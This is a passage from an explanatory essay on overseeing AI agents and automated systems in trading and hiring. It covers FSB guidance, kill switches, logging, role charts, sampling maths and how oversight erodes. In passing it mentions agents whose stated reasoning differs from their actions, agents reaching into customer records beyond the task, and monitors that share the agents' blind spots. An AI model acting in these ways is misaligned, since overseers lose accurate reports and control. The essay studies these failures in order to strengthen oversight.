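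It works less well as a guide to behaviour. If a manager tells a junior trader to raise $1m in cash by Friday, she will probably ask before selling shares at half their value, because she knows roughly what he wants and doesn't want to lose her job. An agent may take the instruction literally, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it. A firm can also run 500 copies of an agent, which could all make the same mistake at once.

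Probation is another control that works poorly for AI agents. Six good months are decent evidence about an employee because she will be much the same person in the seventh, but an agent may have changed by then. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they get new tools or prompts.

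The FSB was probably right to drop the comparison between agents and staff, as long as firms keep the controls. Its draft separately recommended giving each agent its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires, and neither measure depends on that comparison.

### Stopping, logging and approving again

The owner of a system needs the power to stop it without asking anyone, and a deputy needs the same power when the owner is away. The deputy also needs to know what the owner watches for, since Citigroup's usual monitoring desk was on leave when the 2022 basket arrived. A firm can test this by running unannounced drills and timing how long the person on duty takes to stop the system. A trading firm might use a test copy, but an employer can use its live screening tool, since pausing rejections for an hour does almost no harm.

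An organisation can also stop a system partially. The FSB's draft includes a gradual shift from autonomous to human operation in its concept of a kill switch. An employer, for example, could stop its tool from sending rejections while still accepting applications. Having the option of a partial stop makes the owner less reluctant to act on a suspicion.

An agent's log should record what the agent did as well as what it decided. The FSB's draft recommends recording the agent's reasoning at each autonomous decision point, the tools and data it used, and the final outcome. The record of tools is probably the most reliable part, because an agent's written reasoning can differ from its conduct. Tran and Yu, for example, found that agents wrote about price wars but never waged them. The tool record can also show that an agent has started to search customer records its task doesn't require.

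An organisation should re-authorise a system after any change that could alter its decisions, including changes by a vendor. In its draft, the FSB asks firms to consider, before they buy a model, how far the vendor will oversee its own updates. A deployer can also keep a fixed set of old cases and run them again after each update. Suppose a hiring tool advanced 60 of 200 old applicants before an update and still advances 60 afterwards, but 25 of them are different people. Comparing the totals would miss this change, so somebody has to compare the names and find out why the tool now advances those 25.

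### Whether the overseer can do the job

An organisation can assign every task and still choose people who cannot do them. The EDPS's 2025 briefing on human oversight suggests several conditions to check.

Human review protects a job applicant only if it happens before the rejection email goes out. An employer can check this by comparing the time of each review with the time of the email.

Effective oversight also requires reviewers to be free to disagree with the tool, and paperwork can restrict that freedom. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes three paragraphs, a busy recruiter will agree. The employer could ask for a one-sentence reason for either decision.

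Where recruiters rely heavily on the tool, the EDPS would have the employer presume that hiring decisions are automated. The employer should then sample rejections attributed to recruiters, and hear appeals against them, as thoroughly as it does for automatic rejections.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework that Gaube and colleagues published in May 2026, helps an organisation decide who should look for which fault. In its example of video interviews, suppose the software transcribes one accent badly. The hiring manager can prevent an unfair rejection by listening to the applicant's recording, the technician can find the pattern and correct the software, and a compliance officer can insist that the vendor meet its contract. But each may not know what the others have found.

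The employer therefore needs to specify what these people must tell each other, as well as what each of them does. Otherwise the technician might fix the software in March without telling the hiring manager, who would never reconsider the people the software had misheard in February. For each type of fault, the employer should also name one person who must act first, so that two overseers don't each leave it to the other.

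### Two role charts

The first chart is for an invented firm whose trading algorithm has a $20m cap on the total value of its orders.

| Duty | Who has it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Sets limits | risk manager, after hearing the head of trading | the firm's capital, and a count of how often each limit blocks an order |
| Monitors | the trader, and a risk officer who does not report to the trading desk | one screen that shows positions beside their limits |
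| Stops | either of them, alone | a kill switch, and a written promise that a needless stop won't count against them |
| Explains | head of trading, to clients and the regulator | the log of orders, changes and approvals |
| Compensates | the firm, through its finance director | authority to repay clients before anyone sues |

One morning the algorithm starts buying the same shares repeatedly, and the cap blocks it at $20m. The trader thinks the orders are genuine and wants to release another $5m. The risk officer can't find a customer or a strategy behind them, so she stops the algorithm. The firm sells the shares, losing $600,000, or 3%. The chart worked because the risk officer could stop the algorithm even though the trader disagreed, and neither had to find a boss.

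The second chart is for an employer that uses a screening tool.

| Duty | Who has it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Sets limits | hiring manager for the job criteria, head of recruitment for the pass mark | evidence that the criteria matter in the job |
| Monitors | an HR analyst who did not choose the tool | results for everyone who applied, including the rejected |
| Stops | the analyst can pause rejections, and the head of recruitment can switch off the tool | control of the settings without the vendor's help |
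| Explains | a recruiter whose name is in the rejection email | the original application, the score and the main reasons for it |
| Compensates | head of recruitment for lost chances, legal department for claims | power to reopen a vacancy or promise an interview |

Suppose the vendor updates the software, and it now omits jobs from any résumé with two columns. A rejected applicant appeals, and the recruiter opens the original résumé, sees the missing job and advances her. If the recruiter's duty ends there, only that applicant benefits, and others with two-column résumés may still be wrongly rejected.

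Under the chart, she also tells the analyst, who pauses rejections, searches for other two-column résumés and finds 60 more people with missing jobs. The head of recruitment has the tool rescore all 60, and a recruiter reads the files of those who now pass. If a vacancy has already been filled, the head of recruitment can promise an interview for the next suitable one. Re-running old applications on Monday would probably have caught the fault before anyone lost a chance at a job.

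Compensation is the duty an employer is most likely to leave out from its chart. The trading firm has to absorb its $600,000 loss whether or not its chart includes compensation, but the 60 applicants bear their whole loss unless the employer assigns someone to find them.

### How many rejections to check

Most wrongly rejected applicants never appeal, so the employer also has to look for errors itself. It can check a random sample of applications, since it can't reread them all.

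Let p be the share of rejections that are wrong. A rejection picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the employer wants that chance to equal c, the sample it needs is:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of rejections are wrong, the employer must check 299 rejections to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error (ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up). At five minutes each, that takes about 25 hours. If 5% are wrong, 59 checks are enough, but if only 0.1% are wrong, the employer needs 2,995.

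The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 30%, the illustrative rate from the discussion of reviewer accuracy, the errors they can find make up 0.3% of the rejections, and the sample has to grow from 299 to 998. The employer can estimate the recognition rate by adding to the sample some applications that it knows the tool wrongly rejected.

The organisation also has to define what counts as an error. If the system uses a pass mark, a rejection is wrong if a careful reader would have passed the applicant on the written criteria. If it ranks applicants, many good ones miss out because there are few interviews, so a rejection is wrong only if the applicant was better than someone who advanced. To check this, the reviewer also needs to read some of the successful applicants' files, preferably without knowing which ones they are.

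Finding no errors in a sample of 299 decisions does not prove that there were none overall. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. An employer that wrongly rejects nearly 500 of the 50,000 people it turns down each year could therefore find no errors in its sample.

Errors that affect a small group are especially easy to miss. Suppose 5% of rejected applicants have two-column résumés and the tool is wrong about 10% of those. Those errors make up 0.5% of all rejections, so the employer would have to review 598 random rejections for a 95% chance of seeing one. If it suspects that the layout causes errors and samples only rejected two-column résumés, it would have to review 29. A sensible employer would do both, because random samples can reveal problems that nobody suspected.

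Random sampling suits trading orders less well. A fault may send thousands of bad orders within seconds and none for the rest of the year, and the firm will notice it in its accounts sooner than in a sample. Sampling is more useful for work that people do one item at a time, such as closing surveillance alerts. A firm could reopen a random sample of 299 closed alerts to check whether anyone had dismissed a real problem.

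### What oversight costs and how it weakens

How much an approval delay matters depends on the decision. If the price moves 0.2% against a $1m order while it waits for approval, the delay costs $2,000. An employer can hold its rejection emails for two days while somebody checks a sample, and applicants lose only that time.

Requiring approval also reduces the benefit of an agent that can work alone for a long time. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents during 2026 that could run for hours. The bank's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. An agent that stopped every ten minutes to wait for a person's approval would save the bank much less labour.

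Too many escalations can be as bad as too few. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and its triggers send 10% of them to a person for approval. At three minutes each, those 200 approvals take ten hours, so one person will have to rush or fall behind. If the firm narrows the triggers so that only 40 actions need approval, that person can finish in two hours, but the firm should then check a sample of the other 160.

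Firms can also have software watch the agents and alert a person. In its draft, the FSB calls this "AI-in-the-loop" and expects it to become more useful as firms deploy more systems, but adds that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may misread the same things, so the firm should plant faults and count how many the monitor catches, as it would for a human reviewer.

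Some owners have the title without the authority. An HR analyst may be listed as the person who can pause rejections when only the vendor can change the setting, or when the last analyst who paused them was reprimanded. A drill exposes the first problem. The second is harder to find, but the firm can check what happened to people who stopped a system that turned out to be working properly. If nobody has ever stopped one, the firm could ask the owners why.

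Limits also tend to widen through habit. Suppose the firm with the $20m cap raises it by 20% each time it blocks a legitimate trade. Each increase looks modest and has a good reason, but after five of them the cap is almost $50m, and nobody has decided that the firm could afford to lose control of that much. Temporary increases should expire automatically, so that keeping one requires a decision. Citigroup's pandemic-era price limit lasted more than two years because it stayed in force until someone decided to end it.

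Approval triggers can weaken in the same way. After approving 200 of an agent's orders without finding a mistake, a trader will reasonably ask why she still has to check them. The FSB's draft allows a firm to move between forms of oversight on the basis of performance, so relaxing the trigger may be the right decision. But 200 clean approvals are weaker evidence of the agent's reliability than they seem. If 1% of its orders were wrong and she recognised every error, she would still have a 13% chance of seeing none in 200. If she had approved the orders without reading them, the approvals would be no evidence of its reliability.
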